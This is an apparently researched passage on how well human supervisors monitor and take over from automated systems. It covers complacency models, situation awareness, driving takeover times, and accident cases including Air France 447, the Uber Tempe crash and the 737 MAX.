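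The Tornado case is an imperfect example of automation bias, because the crew had very little evidence against the machine's classification, and the one check they made seemed to confirm it. Their lack of information mattered as much as any lack of scrutiny. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. That would help a crew with a working link to headquarters and some practice in recognising false alarms, but it would have helped much less when a crew had neither and only one minute to decide. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), a survey of research on process automation, cites a study suggesting that a machine may handle failures better than a person when time is critical, but that a person should take over in most other cases. Time was critical for the Patriot crew, but the machine itself had failed.

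### The case that checking less is rational

Some researchers object to the word "complacency". Moray and Inagaki wrote in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*), when the fault may lie in the system's design.

Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can look at everything at once, so looking at one display leaves less time for the others. A sensible person looks most often where trouble is likely or would be serious, and only occasionally at a display that almost never shows trouble. Even on the best possible schedule, that person will miss some failures that come and go between glances. To prove complacency, a researcher therefore has to show that someone looked less often than the best schedule requires, not just that they missed a failure. Someone who looks more often than that is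 too sceptical and neglects other work as a result.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that each check costs *c* because it interrupts other work, that faults begin at random at a rate of λ per second, and that an unnoticed fault does harm *h* every second. A person who checks every *T* seconds pays *c*/*T* per second for checking. Faults last *T*/2 seconds on average before the next check, so they cost λ*hT*/2 per second. The total is lowest when

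*T* = √(2*c* / λ*h*)

If faults become a hundred times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. In the invented figures below, each check counts as a loss of 1 unit, and an unnoticed fault as a loss of 2 units a second.

| | Frequent faults | Rare faults |
|---|---|---|
| One fault every | 100 seconds | 10,000 seconds |
| Best interval between checks | 10 seconds | 100 seconds |
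| Cost of checks per 1,000 seconds | 100 | 10 |
| Cost of faults per 1,000 seconds | 100 | 10 |
| Faults noticed within 10 seconds | 100% | 10% |

The person is following the best possible schedule, and the total loss has fallen by nine tenths. If they kept checking every ten seconds, the loss would be about five times as high as it needs to be. But an experimenter who counted only faults noticed within ten seconds would see detection fall from 100% to 10% and might call the person complacent.

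How often a person should check depends on how much harm an unnoticed fault does. If that harm were a hundred times greater per second, the best interval between checks for the rare faults would again be ten seconds. An airline pilot may therefore have to check a very reliable machine often, while a student in a laboratory, who loses nothing when a simulated engine overheats, may not.

Direct evidence on whether people check at the best rate is mixed. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied a cost model to data from a flight simulation with one automated task. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the model's optimum, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. In this model the best schedule was the same at every level of reliability,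 so reliability alone would not have justified checking less. Whether reliability justifies checking less depends on how the modeller sets the costs.

Eye-tracking results are harder to reconcile with the rational account. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. All else being equal, someone dividing attention optimally would have looked most at the least reliable display. Participants instead spread their gaze about evenly, and a display's reliability made little difference to how well they caught its failures. They seem to have formed one impression of the whole system. A supervisor who does the same may trust a poor component too much because a few others are very good.

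MITRE (2021), in a review of research on complacency, describes an experiment in which 40 students steered and managed fuel by hand while monitoring an automated system. Students who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency did worse at both noticing failures and steering. This makes it unlikely that they missed failures because they had sensibly moved their attention to steering, which should have improved their steering, but it doesn't rule out that explanation for other people. These students also reported more boredom and everyday mental slips, so the questionnaire may have picked out people who were less attentive in general.

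### What a fair test would need

A fair test of complacency has to compare people's checking with the best possible schedule. That schedule depends on how often the machine fails and how serious each kind of mistake is, so participants need to know both or have time to learn them. The researcher has to record how often participants check, what they catch and how many false alarms they raise. A second group should do the same task by hand, as in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, to show which failures a person can see at all.

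Such a test needs many participants if failures are kept realistically rare, because a machine that fails once per session yields only one yes-or-no result per person. With 73 participants, the 34% who noticed the target that the near-perfect system overlooked could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 45%. Adding failures would narrow that range, but it would also teach participants to expect them, which changes the behaviour under study.

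New proposals instead test human checkers repeatedly on the job. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes using detection tests to estimate how much a human checker adds to an automated one. The method is also meant to reveal automation bias and checkers who have stopped being effective without anyone noticing. Like Srivastava's planted errors, it covers only errors that someone has specified in advance.

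Existing experiments give fairly good evidence that people miss many of a machine's failures, especially silent ones, when they have other work to do and the machine is steady and reliable. A missed failure does the same harm whether the supervisor was careless or sensibly busy, and even a supervisor on the best possible schedule misses what happens between checks. The remedy does depend on the cause, because telling people to be more vigilant could help only those who check too little. If someone already checks as often as the work allows, the organisation has to make checks easier, take away competing tasks or give more time to respond.

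The rational defence also assumes that the supervisor knows the current failure rate. In an open world, that rate can change without notice. Suppose the person in the example checks every 100 seconds, and a novelty makes faults a hundred times more frequent. The old schedule, which was ideal before the change, now leads to about five times the total loss of the best one. The supervisor can discover the change only by catching failures, and with checks this far apart, the first few may cause harm before the next check.

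## What happens to situation awareness when a machine does the work?

People who leave a task to a machine often lose track of what is going on, and they are slower to take over when the machine fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Looking at the displays more often only partly helps, because a person can read the right number and still not understand what it means. The evidence is fairly consistent for students in simple simulations, but researchers disagree about whether the findings apply to trained professionals.

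### Perception, understanding and projection

Mica Endsley, an American engineer who gave situation awareness its first formal definition in 1988, divides it into three levels: perception, understanding and projection (her term for anticipating what comes next).

In a hypothetical fuel depot, a computer fills a tank and should close the inlet valve when the tank is 80% full. The display shows 84%, rising by two percentage points a minute. Perception means seeing the figure and that it is rising. Understanding means realising that the tank should have stopped filling, so the valve has probably stuck open. Projection means working out that the tank will overflow in eight minutes, before a technician who needs ten minutes can reach the valve.

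An operator can fail at any of these levels. One who sees 84% and assumes the tank is filling normally has perceived the reading correctly but misunderstood it. Another may understand the fault and send the technician without calculating when the tank will overflow, and then be surprised by the spill.

### Freezing the simulation

To measure awareness, Endsley stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and questions the person. At the depot, the questions might be how full the tank is, whether the valve has closed as the computer ordered, and whether the tank will overflow in the next ten minutes. The experimenter checks the answers against the simulator's record. Each question tests one level of awareness, so the scores can show at which level a person's awareness fails.

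An old complaint about situation awareness is that the concept is circular. An investigator may infer from a bad response that operators had lost situation awareness, and then use that loss to explain the response. Freezing the simulation avoids this problem because researchers can measure what operators know before they respond, then test whether that knowledge predicts what they do.

Critics of the method argue that questioning operators while their screens are blank tests memory. A good operator may not bother to memorise a figure that is always on display, and knowing where to look may matter more. Some researchers therefore leave the displays on and time how quickly people answer. The questions can also hint at what to watch for next. People running a realistic exercise rarely want it stopped repeatedly, so the blank-screen method is hardest to use with the experts whose awareness matters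 most.

Researchers also dispute how well the scores predict performance. *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025), a defence of the field against its critics, cites Endsley's 2021 review of 243 studies. There, 89% of the studies with objective measures found that awareness predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. Taken at face value, that correlation means differences in awareness account for about a fifth of the variation in performance. Critics replied that the review had counted only positive and statistically significant correlations, which guarantees a favourable result and inflates the average.

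### Why watching differs from doing

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) describes an experiment in which students did a navigation task with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. When the system failed, the students had to decide for themselves, and poor situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. Students were more aware of the situation when they had shared the decisions with the system than when they had left everything to it.

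Navigation was the students' only task, so competing work can't explain the result, though it could in the 1993 flight simulations by Parasuraman and colleagues. The students also had to make a decision that the machine had been making for them, rather than just spot a failure on a gauge. Endsley and Kiris concluded that a shift from active to passive processing of information most likely caused the poor awareness.

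At the depot, an operator who fills the tank by hand has to know how fast it fills to decide when to close the valve. If the level keeps rising after the valve is closed, the operator finds out at once that something is wrong. When a computer fills the tank, the operator can go a whole shift without working out the filling rate, and gets no such feedback. This fits with memory research by Slamecka and Graf, who showed in 1978 that people remember words they have produced themselves better than words they have only read.

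A watcher's knowledge also goes out of date. An operator who checked the tank three minutes ago saw that it was 78% full and filling normally, which was correct at the time. Someone filling it by hand would have to check again before it reached 80%, but someone watching a machine fill it has no fixed reason to.

Automation can improve awareness too, because it gives people more time to take in information. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) found that awareness tended to rise with the amount of automation in a dynamic control task. Later experiments suggest that the benefit disappears once people have other tasks to fill the time. An employer who automates a job so that one person can supervise several machines should therefore not expect this benefit.

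### Mode confusion

A person who understands the outside world can still misjudge what the machine is currently doing. This is called mode confusion, and it often happens because the same control has different effects in different modes.

An Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. Slides from 2000 by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list the crash as a possible case of mode confusion, in which the crew set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The same dial set either value, depending on the mode. At an approach speed of about 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is a little under 900 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended nearly four times as fast as the crew intended. On this account, the autopilot followed its settings, and there was no malfunction to trigger an alarm.

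Such mistakes are common in accidents involving automation. In 2019, Gawron documented 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, and in 38% of them someone had selected the wrong mode or disengaged a system by accident. These cases show that experienced professionals make such mistakes, but they can't show how often crews make and correct them.

SA Technologies attributes these problems to complex systems and to people's poor mental models of how those systems work. Each added mode gives the supervisor more to track, especially if the machine can change modes by itself.

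### Does more automation make failures worse?

Automation comes in degrees. A hospital system might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or give the treatment through an automatic pump. Each stage leaves the doctor less to do. The lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the claim that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails.

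Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A value of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher result, −1 that it always went with a lower one, and 0 that there was no consistent relationship.

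| | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people felt it | 12 | −0.24 |

The harm seemed greatest when automation chose the action as well as analysing the information. Among the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. On this evidence, a doctor who gets an automated diagnosis but still chooses the treatment would cope better with a failure than one who also gets the treatment recommended.

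These figures measure how consistent the effect is, not its size, so a designer can't use them to predict how many seconds or errors an extra degree of automation will add. The awareness result is also weaker than it looks. Five of the 11 experiments found less awareness with more automation, four found no difference and two found more. Some experiments measured awareness indirectly by treating a missed failure as a sign of poor awareness, which is the circular reasoning that freezing the simulation was meant to avoid.

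Only three of the 18 experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same effects among licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Eight crews carried out realistic procedures, once by hand and once at each of three degrees of automation, and dealt with a relief valve that had failed to close. The crews' awareness rose with automation. They handled the stuck valve about equally well at every degree, and their workload did not fall as expected. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

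In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. The valve failed, but the automated procedure system kept working, and a working aid might well help a crew deal with a fault elsewhere in the plant. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the gains from automation with the losses.

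Their other objections concern measurement. The awareness questionnaire asked crews how important various readings were, not what the readings were at the time. In the depot, an operator may know that the tank level matters without knowing that it has reached 84%. The crews also answered after the scenario ended, when they might already have worked out what had happened. When asked about their own experience, they reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

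With only eight crews, the study could also easily have missed a moderate harm. A simple comparison of two conditions across eight crews has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is a little larger than its standard deviation across crews. Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Harder They Fall* (2020) answered each objection and kept the original conclusion.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson returned to this question in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argue that definitions have been too narrow or too broad, and discuss aviation cases that a narrow definition would leave out. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, for example, a faulty sensor misled an autothrottle that was otherwise working. This is a fair point about real accidents, and it matters for open-world systems, which often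 fail because the world has changed while every component still works. But the nuclear experiment still doesn't test such cases, because the stuck valve did not mislead the procedure system.

Other studies of skilled work are inconclusive. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants. The more automated procedures improved performance and reduced workload but lowered awareness. In 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman gave 20 experienced air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The controllers did better with the aid when it worked. When it was unreliable, they did somewhat worse than without it, but the difference could have been due to chance.

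The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's summary sheet, *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, presents it as a general fact that people are less aware of the situation when they work with automation and AI, and that they take over less effectively as a result. That claim is stronger than this evidence allows. It is a reasonable working assumption, since the student experiments lean that way and accidents show that professionals are also susceptible, but nobody has measured the size of the effect in skilled work. A convincing test would need many more expert crews, automation that itself fails without warning, and questions about the current state of the plant.

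Generative AI raises the same question for people with no training in supervision. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) observes that these systems gather information, analyse it, decide and act all at once, which puts them well past the point where the meta-analysis found the greatest harm. According to the commentary, it is still an open question whether the lumberjack effect is weaker, stronger or different for their users.

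### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, BEA, gives the sequence second by second. The captain had left for a rest about ten minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected.

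The crash took four minutes and 23 seconds. The aircraft climbed until it stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. The events in the table come from the BEA, and the last column is an interpretation based on what the pilots said and did.

| Time | Event | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect. The flying pilot takes the controls and raises the nose. | Perception holds: the pilot knows at once that the autopilot is off. |
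| 2:10:16 | The other pilot says "we've lost the speeds". Neither starts the procedure for unreliable airspeed. | Understanding fails: they see the symptom but don't connect it with the procedure. |
| 2:10:16 to 2:10:50 | The aircraft climbs and slows. The other pilot notices late and asks the flying pilot several times to descend, but the correction is too small. | Perception of the flight path is late. Projection fails: neither acts as if a stall is coming. |
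| 2:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously, for 54 seconds. The flying pilot increases thrust and keeps raising the nose. | Understanding fails: the crew do not recognise the approach to a stall. |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds the speed readings become invalid and the warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. | Perception is now difficult, and understanding still fails. |
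| About 2:12:17 | The flying pilot lowers the nose. The speed readings return, and so does the stall warning. | Understanding fails: nobody diagnoses the stall. |
| 2:13:32 | The flying pilot says they are about to reach 10,000 feet. | Perception of the altitude is correct, but the crew still don't know why they are falling. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. | |

Most of the failures were in understanding what was happening. The crew noticed the missing speeds within 11 seconds, and the left-hand display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds. A stall warning sounded continuously for nearly a minute, and for part of that time three airspeed displays agreed. A supervisor who is merely inattentive can recover by looking at the instruments, but these pilots were already looking at them.

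The flying pilot failed at projection even though he already had the relevant knowledge. At about two o'clock he had told his colleague that they couldn't climb much because the air was too warm. Ten minutes later he took the aircraft from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet. He may have forgotten the limit under pressure, or may never have meant to climb so far.

The stall warning may have made the situation harder to understand. It stopped when the stall was at its worst, because the measurements had become invalid, and came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. A pilot relying on the warning alone could have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

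Being out of the loop only partly explains the accident. The copilots were engaged with the flight. They had discussed the weather, warned the cabin crew of turbulence, changed course and slowed down. The autopilot did not fail silently, and all three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–2009 training season. BEA lists both poor control inputs and failures of understanding among the causes, and many of its 41 recommendations concern training, cockpit design and other matters beyond the crew's attention. We can't use one accident to distinguish what the pilots lost by leaving the flying to the autopilot from what they had never properly learned.

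The captain's part is easier to interpret because, although he was the most experienced of the three, with nearly 11,000 flying hours, he had missed the events that explained what he now saw. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to get a feel for the process, but the captain had only two minutes and 46 seconds to do so.

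## Can a supervisor take over in time?

A supervisor can usually take over in time if an alarm sounds several seconds before harm and the right response is obvious. Without an alarm, the supervisor can take all the available time just to notice the problem. In driving simulators, people respond to an alarm in about three seconds on average, but some take more than twenty, and their steering can stay unsteady for over half a minute. Airline crews regularly handle malfunctions successfully, but they have help that a lone driver doesn't.

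### Hands, decision, control

Two studies of "takeover time" may not have measured the same thing, because the term can mean the time until a driver grabs the wheel, starts to steer or has the car under steady control. Suppose a driver is reading a message while the car drives itself towards a closed lane, and an alarm sounds. Dropping the phone and grabbing the wheel may take a second. Seeing the closure, looking for a gap and starting to steer takes longer. After changing lanes, the car may weave for a while before the driver steadies it.

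Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, reviewed 100 articles on the subject. Some researchers measure takeover time until the driver is physically ready to steer or brake. Others measure it until the first deliberate input, which they usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Drivers take about the same time to get physically ready in most situations, possibly because grabbing the wheel is close to a reflex. The time to a deliberate input varies much more.

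Even that second measure is only a rough guide to when the driver has made a decision. A startled driver may brake hard before understanding what is wrong, and the simulator would record this as a fast takeover.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of results, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. It measured take-over time from the alarm, or from the event on the road if there was no alarm, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

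In comparisons within the same study, holding a phone or other device added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time. People were one second faster the second time they took over than the first. This effect of practice matters for open-world systems because a supervisor who meets a novelty has had no practice with it.

Drivers were also faster in urgent situations, averaging 2.25 seconds compared with 3.95 when there was little urgency. Some of the long times therefore came from drivers who saw no reason to hurry. But Liang found that drivers with very little time tend to overreact.

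The range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds describes group averages. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, stress that individual drivers may have taken much longer than their group's average, and that the analysis did not cover how well anyone drove after taking over.

Some takeovers can take much longer than the average. In the studies that reported both figures, the mean takeover time was about 12% above the median, because a few slow drivers pull the mean up. If individual times follow a log-normal curve, as reaction times often do, we can use that gap to roughly estimate how common slow takeovers are. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, about 40% of takeovers would take longer than the mean, 5% longer than 5.3 seconds, and 1% longer than 7.4 seconds.

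Many experiments give drivers seven seconds to take over, and Mercedes-Benz, according to Liang, gives them ten on the road. On these assumptions, seven seconds would be too short for about one takeover in 70, and for about one in 19 among people holding a device, who took 3.61 seconds on average. Neither rate is negligible for a carmaker with a million takeovers a year, since even the lower one would mean about 14,000 late takeovers.

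Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control at 70 mph with no danger ahead, sometimes after reading and sometimes after only monitoring the car. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The median was about 4.5 seconds after monitoring and about 6 after reading, but the longest time came from a driver who had only been monitoring.

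The drivers in this experiment had no reason to rush, so the results are weak evidence of how quickly people can respond in an emergency. But the drivers received a request every 30 to 45 seconds, which gave them far more practice than a real supervisor would get. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) concludes that designers should plan for the full range of drivers. If a car gives everyone the short warning that suits emergencies, some people will swerve or brake harshly during an ordinary handover and endanger others.

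Professional test drivers are quicker. Liang cites an analysis of 1,143 takeovers during road tests in California, in which the average takeover time for each of four manufacturers was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. But being ready to take over was these drivers' job, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a car's owner will take over after an hour on the motorway.

### How long control stays unsteady

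A driver who touches the brake has only started to take over. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) observed 37 drivers for a minute after a simulated car gave them back control on a motorway. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds.

For about the first ten seconds, the drivers barely corrected their steering, and the car stayed close to the middle of its lane. They then overcorrected, and the car wandered more. Their steering became steady only after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, a car covers about 1.2 kilometres in 40 seconds.

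For the first five seconds after the automation switched off, the car was still following the line the automation had left it on, so a test that stopped then would have recorded a smooth takeover. When the automation had switched off because the driver was looking away, the driver's gaze also stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds, and the driver would have had trouble with a second hazard during that time.

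This is one simulator study on a fairly easy road, and a driver whose steering is still settling may well be able to brake for an obstacle. The finding matters most when the supervisor has a precise task, such as steering through roadworks.

### When no alarm sounds

Of the 520 conditions that Zhang and colleagues analysed, 486 included a request to take over. Such a request does much of the supervisor's work, because it says that something is wrong, when to act and who has to do it. In a silent failure, the supervisor has to find all of this out. The time left for a response is then

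time left = time from the first visible sign to harm − time taken to notice it

Studies that directly compared takeovers with and without a request found that a request shortened takeover time by 0.58 seconds on average. The benefit is probably larger in real supervision, because participants in a simulator expect something to happen and rarely wait long for it. The average can also leave out the worst failures, since someone who never notices the hazard has no takeover time.

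Liang limits the search for better warning times to situations the car can detect well in advance, such as roadworks or the end of a motorway. For sudden hazards, Liang says the car needs an automatic fallback. An open-world system may not detect the problem at all, in which case it will neither warn the driver nor start its fallback.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver employed by Uber sat behind the wheel to supervise the car. The times below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

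| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman. The software classes her as a vehicle. | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object. The software predicts that it will stay still. | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object. | Looking down |
| 2.6 | The software classes her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path. | Looking down |
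| 1.5 | The software detects an unknown object partly in the car's path and plans to steer around it. | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The software finds a bicycle fully in the path, with no room to steer around it. It holds back the brakes for one second and gives no alert. | Looking down |
| About 1.0 | Braking is still on hold. | Looks up |
| 0.2 | The software plans a gradual slowdown and sounds its first alert. | Looking at the road |
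| 0.02 | The automation disengages. | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph. | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving across the road. People cross away from crosswalks every day, so a person watching the road would have understood at once what she was doing.

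The software had been changing its classification of an object ahead for about four seconds without giving the safety driver any sign of this, and it sounded no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. Even the fastest group in the meta-analysis needed 0.69 seconds on average to take over.

An alert 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software detected the emergency, would hardly have been better. Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, so it needed about 22 metres to stop from 44 mph. At that speed it covered 22 metres in 1.1 seconds, which would have left the driver a tenth of a second to respond. A useful alert had to come earlier, while the software's classification of the object was still uncertain. Such uncertainty may be common on city streets, so earlier alerts would also have meant more false ones.

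Uber held back the brakes for the same reason, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. It left emergencies mainly to the safety driver:

- The software could not brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, which is about three quarters of what the car could do on that road.
- If braking at that limit could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard even to make the collision less severe.
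- Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its software was driving.
- Only one employee sat in each car, after the company had moved away from using two.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was that a phone had distracted the safety driver. In the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, the driver looked down towards the centre console 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Because the driver was distracted, the crash is weak evidence about how fast an attentive supervisor can act.

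The Uber crash is evidence about the company's design, which was safe only if the driver paid attention for the whole trip. The driver had also taken a long glance away from the same stretch of road 23 minutes earlier, without any consequence. The NTSB called this kind of distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and listed Uber's failure to guard against it as a contributing cause. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's safety systems available again and allowed its own software to brake even when it could not avoid a collision.

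### Supervised driving systems

Ordinary drivers now have a similar job. Many new cars can steer and control their speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Tesla calls its most capable system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and Ford sells a hands-free system for main highways called BlueCruise.

In April 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed a long investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. It described 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. Five seconds is nearly twice the average takeover time in simulators, but these drivers had no alarm. Because the sample includes only crashes, it can't show how often drivers noticed a hazard and prevented a crash.

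NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. Among other things, it asked whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. When a car stops correctly at a red light and then pulls away before the light changes, even an attentive driver has very little time to intervene.

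NHTSA began investigating BlueCruise after two fatal crashes in 2024, in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles at night. In January 2025 it reported that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects detected at long range when travelling at 62 mph or more, to avoid false detections. Uber's engineers had also reduced false alarms by leaving a rare and dangerous case to the driver. A driver who has watched the car slow smoothly behind moving traffic for months has little reason to expect that it may not brake for a stopped car.

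### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed even though their pilots had many alarms and several minutes to respond. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157.

Both aircraft had a function called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS automatically moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. On both flights the sensor was wrong. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would start again five seconds later if the sensor still gave a high reading. To stop it for good, they had to use a separate pair of cutout switches.

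The NTSB's 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* examines what Boeing expected pilots to do. Following guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement, take "immediate action" to counter it, and follow a procedure they knew by heart. On that basis, it rated the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". A system's safety requirements depend on this rating, so Boeing's confidence that pilots would react quickly lowered the standard the system had to meet.

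Boeing had tested its assumption on pilots in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the stabiliser's movement. It left out the sensor fault that would cause this movement in real life, and all the fault's other effects. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit.

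These alerts slowed the pilots because one fault produced several symptoms. Many systems used the same sensor, and its bad reading set off alerts that each pointed to a different problem, with none identifying MCAS. While pulling on the controls to keep the nose up, the crew had to work out which problem was causing the others and which procedure to carry out first. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can overload people mentally and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or put the wrong task first.

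The two crews failed at different points. The Lion Air pilots had their hands on the controls within seconds and countered the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes, but they never reached the right decision, which was to use the cutout switches.

The Ethiopian crew made the correct diagnosis but never got the aircraft under stable control. They discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data indicate that they used them. By then the stabiliser was pushing the nose down, and with the electric motor disconnected they had to keep pulling back on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the motor was working again, which suggests that they had turned the switches back on. MCAS then lowered the nose once more.

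An alarm can therefore slow a supervisor's response as well as speed it up. In driving simulator studies, an alarm usually has one meaning, and the driver only has to brake or steer. A novel situation is more likely to resemble the 737 MAX case, because an unexpected condition can disrupt several parts of a system at once, and no alert exists for the underlying cause. The NTSB recommended testing pilots with all the alerts that a fault would set off, and developing displays that show the most urgent action first. The crew of Air France 447 had earlier also failed to connect a series of messages with the right procedure.

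### One person, many vehicles

Supervisors of driverless taxis work from a distance, and one person may serve many cars. In remote driving, the supervisor steers the car over a data link. In remote assistance, which Waymo uses, the car keeps driving itself and sends a request for advice or confirmation when its confidence in a decision is low.

Remote assistance largely avoids the need to take over within seconds, because the car can wait for an answer. But it works only if waiting is safe and the car's software detects that it needs help. The human assistant also has not seen what led up to the request, and has to understand the scene from the car's cameras and sensors.

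One person can serve many cars as long as the cars need help at different times. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, so many Waymo cars needed confirmation at dark traffic signals at once that replies were delayed. Waymo says it had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller.

An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. A fleet has 1,000 cars, and each answer takes 30 seconds. On an ordinary day, a car asks for help once every two hours of driving. During a power cut, it asks once every five minutes. A car that is waiting stays where it is and sends no further requests. When all the staff are busy all the time, the average wait is

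wait = (cars × answer time ÷ staff) − driving time between requests − answer time

| | Ordinary day | Power cut | Power cut, twice the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff on duty | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Requests answered per hour | About 500 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Average wait for an answer | Almost none | 44.5 minutes | 19.5 minutes |
| Cars moving at any moment | Nearly all | 100 | 200 |

On the ordinary day, about four of the ten assistants are busy at any moment, and about one request in 90 has to wait. During the power cut, the same team leaves nine in ten cars standing still, although every assistant is working as fast as before. Keeping all the cars moving would take about 90 assistants.

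Staffing for such a day would be expensive, and a yearly average would not show the need for it. Waymo chose instead to make its cars ask for help less often. It said it would give them information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. This should reduce delays, but it also removes a human check in unusual conditions. A different kind of event could still make every car ask for help at once.

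### Flights that crews save

Accident reports underrepresent supervisors' successes, because investigators rarely write a report when a person prevents the accident. The day before Lion Air 610 crashed, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. The control column shook for the whole flight, the speed and altitude readings disagreed, and MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose. The captain stopped this with the cutout switches, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand until they landed.

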